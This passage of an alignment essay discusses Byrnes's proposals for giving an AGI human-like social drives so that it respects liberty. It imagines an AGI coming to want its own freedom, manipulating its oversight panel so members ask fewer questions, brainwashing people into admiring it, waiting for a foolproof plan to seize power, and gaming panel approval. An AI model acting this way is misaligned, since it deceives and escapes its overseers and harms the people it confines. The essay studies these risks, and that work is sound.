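Byrnes is inclined to have the AGI care specifically about people, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. A reader adds that concern may fade with geographical or ideological distance. Someone ten times as far away would get a hundredth of the concern if it fell with the square of distance, and a ten-thousandth if it fell with the fourth power. The reader imagines that an AGI devoted to one country's national security might fiercely protect the liberty of people in that country, such as Ruth, and ignore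 that of foreigners.

It is hard to predict whether praise for defending human freedom would also make the AGI want its own. Suppose the panel often praises it for defending human freedom but never discusses the AGI's freedom. Every praised thought includes both "freedom" and "humans", so the learning rule splits the credit between them, and each is worth about 0.49 after 20 lessons. "Freedom" then adds value to any thought that contains it, such as "I could be free of my makers", so the AGI might come to want its own freedom without being taught to.

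Suppose the makers notice this and add 20 lessons in which the panel responds to any plea for the AGI's own freedom with disapproval worth −1. The disapproval attaches partly to "freedom" itself, whose value drops to about −0.24, and the value of the thought of human freedom falls from 0.99 to 0.25. If the makers instead mix the two kinds of lesson from the start, "freedom" stays close to 0 while "humans" rises towards 1. The AGI would then favour human freedom because it liked humans, while placing almost no value on freedom itself.

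A learner could avoid this by treating "human freedom" as a single concept with its own value. Whether it does would depend partly on its training cases, especially if they include animals and other machines as well as people. The panel's reasons could also matter. If its members say that Ruth should be free because confinement makes her suffer, the AGI's own claim to freedom depends on whether it can suffer. If they say that anyone with plans of their own should be free to pursue them, the AGI already seems to qualify.

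The AGI would also find arguments that it deserves liberty itself. Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that AIs will probably be conscious and share many human moral concepts, even if they don't share our preferences, so he sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than we do. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that if some AIs matter morally in their own right, we may owe them some say over their own values. In that case, training an AGI to love human freedom might violate its rights. Conitzer imagines humans who were aligned to ants and never developed science, but takes no position on whether a superintelligent AI should be free.

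On Byrnes's account, such arguments can change what an AGI wants by connecting a new idea to something it already values. An AGI that valued freedom in general might therefore find Barnett persuasive, while one that valued humans but not freedom could understand his argument fully without being persuaded.

### When nobody can catch it

A very powerful AGI would face an extreme form of the no-audience test. Byrnes's pessimist points out that Byrnes can picture someone catching him in a lie only because it seems at least slightly possible. To a sufficiently powerful AGI, the idea of being caught might be as incoherent as a spherical octagon. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward helps people of roughly equal power cooperate but would not restrain an AGI far more powerful than everyone else.

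A powerful AGI that still wanted real admiration could be worse than one that no longer cared about it. It might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than any human can now.

Less drastic methods might be enough. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes explains why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. They choose company that makes them feel good, and the people around them become more eager to please because they especially want an important person's approval. Byrnes, who considers himself frank and independent-minded, says he has felt this pull when talking to famous people he admires. The AGI could create a similar effect by favouring panel members who liked its reports. The others might then ask fewer questions about Ruth.

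The optimist expects pride in respecting liberty to be a more reliable motive than fear of discovery, because an AGI that was only afraid of discovery would wait until it had a plan that couldn't fail and then take people's liberty away. The optimist also hopes that, if human virtue needs occasional real approval, engineers might identify the mechanism responsible and adjust it in machines.

Byrnes concludes that such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of setup, and he is most hopeful about the desire-first route. That route is harder to apply to liberty, because its direct version requires an innate liking for autonomy, which is probably one of the traits engineers would least want in an AGI that nobody could restrain.

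One reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes making the AGI strongly averse to risk instead of relying on its virtue. Whatever else it wanted, it would then prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replies that the payment matters only while people control the AGI's resources, and that once it can safely take whatever it likes, it has no reason to care about their offer. The reader answers that an AGI could stay just as averse to risk as it grew richer, and that people could make cooperation at least as safe for it as rebellion, but concedes that Byrnes has found a real flaw in the plan. Even if the plan worked, the AGI would value liberty only as a means, leaving Ruth's door unlocked because somebody paid it to.

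### Whether its reactions should keep changing

The pessimist's doubts about power rest partly on what Byrnes calls the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. If the panel's verdicts train the AGI's gut reactions to what respects or violates liberty, Byrnes sees a problem whether this training continues or stops.

If it continues, the panel's verdicts will eventually stop measuring what the makers intended. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises for it. Suppose a new implant makes residents ask to stay indoors. The panel approves because Ruth is getting what she asks for, and the AGI learns to count the implant as respecting her liberty.

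If training stops, the AGI's reactions stay the same while the world and the AGI's understanding of it change. For example, an AGI that learned to recoil from locked doors might, decades later, look after people whose minds run on computers. Doors don't confine these people, and it may be unclear whether pausing one of them overnight is a form of imprisonment. The AGI might fail to react to a serious violation, or react to something harmless.

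The simulated berry growers faced a simple version of this choice. They did better when the researchers froze their learned sense of what the group punished. But the berries stayed the same throughout, so freezing couldn't leave the agents with an outdated idea of what a berry was. If an AGI helped to invent new technologies, freezing would probably leave some of its concepts outdated.

### Whether its values should stay fixed

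Byrnes uses the term *value drift dilemma* for the choice of whether to lock in some of an AGI's values, such as opposition to torture. Without locked-in values, its makers can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking values in rules out moral progress and risks making the AGI brittle. Engineers in 1800 might have locked in a love of liberty that left out women and slaves, and engineers today could make a similar mistake about animals or the AGI itself.

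Byrnes says he kept rejecting plans because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting the alternatives because of the other side. He now regards both dilemmas as facts of life that humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the AGI's reactions keep changing and leave its values open, because human societies already live that way. He would trust the AGI to use foresight to protect what matters to it. He also prefers an AGI that starts by giving advice, which would postpone some of the technological upheaval, though he thinks philosophical reflection alone could severely disrupt the AGI's concepts.

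The comparison with human societies has a weakness. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI safety, has objected to Byrnes that we can entrust the future to the next generation only because that generation can't do anything irreversible. Later generations have been able to correct earlier ones' mistakes, and a sufficiently powerful AGI might make that impossible. Byrnes accepts that relying on such an AGI would be a single point of failure for the whole future, but he doubts anyone can avoid it.

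A reader suggests that the AGI should predict where a series of changes to its values would lead before it accepts any of them. It could then refuse a change because it foresaw that the series would end in torture. But it might also defend every accidental quirk of its starting values in the same way, so the reader would combine a decent starting point with some commitment to following human feedback.

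An AGI that tried this with liberty would have to distinguish growth in the ideal from decay. Extending liberty to people whom earlier generations excluded looks like growth, while redefining it as contentment looks like decay. Approval Reward does not distinguish the two, because it favours whatever the people the AGI admires approve of.

*Social drives 2* cites Wei Dai on how people can come to enjoy an activity, or believe in a principle, only because others do. The result is a "semi-arbitrary" status game, and it is very hard to predict what the players will end up caring about. Dai thinks most people's morality is largely such a game, in which they compete to appear virtuous. Part of him is therefore more afraid of many futures in which people successfully align AI with their values than of one in which AI wipes out life.

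If AGIs learn their values from the people around them, they could use enormous power to pursue the ideals that currently earn people social approval. If many AGIs mainly want one another's approval, they could develop their own shared ideals. Those might include liberty, but the AGIs might instead come to admire punctuality above everything and confine people to make sure they are never late.

One researcher replied to Dai that almost everyone's morality depends on something like status. That includes the moral philosophers Dai contrasts with other people, whose group just awards status differently. On this view, status games have produced careful moral reasoning as well as cruelty, so an AGI that played one would not necessarily turn out badly.

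Byrnes also thinks innate feelings limit what people will care about. Movements draw on motives such as compassion and righteous indignation, and no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Sympathy could limit the AGIs' game in the same way, since they would find it unpleasant to enforce an ideal that made Ruth miserable. Sympathy would protect her much less if the AGIs could also change what made her miserable.
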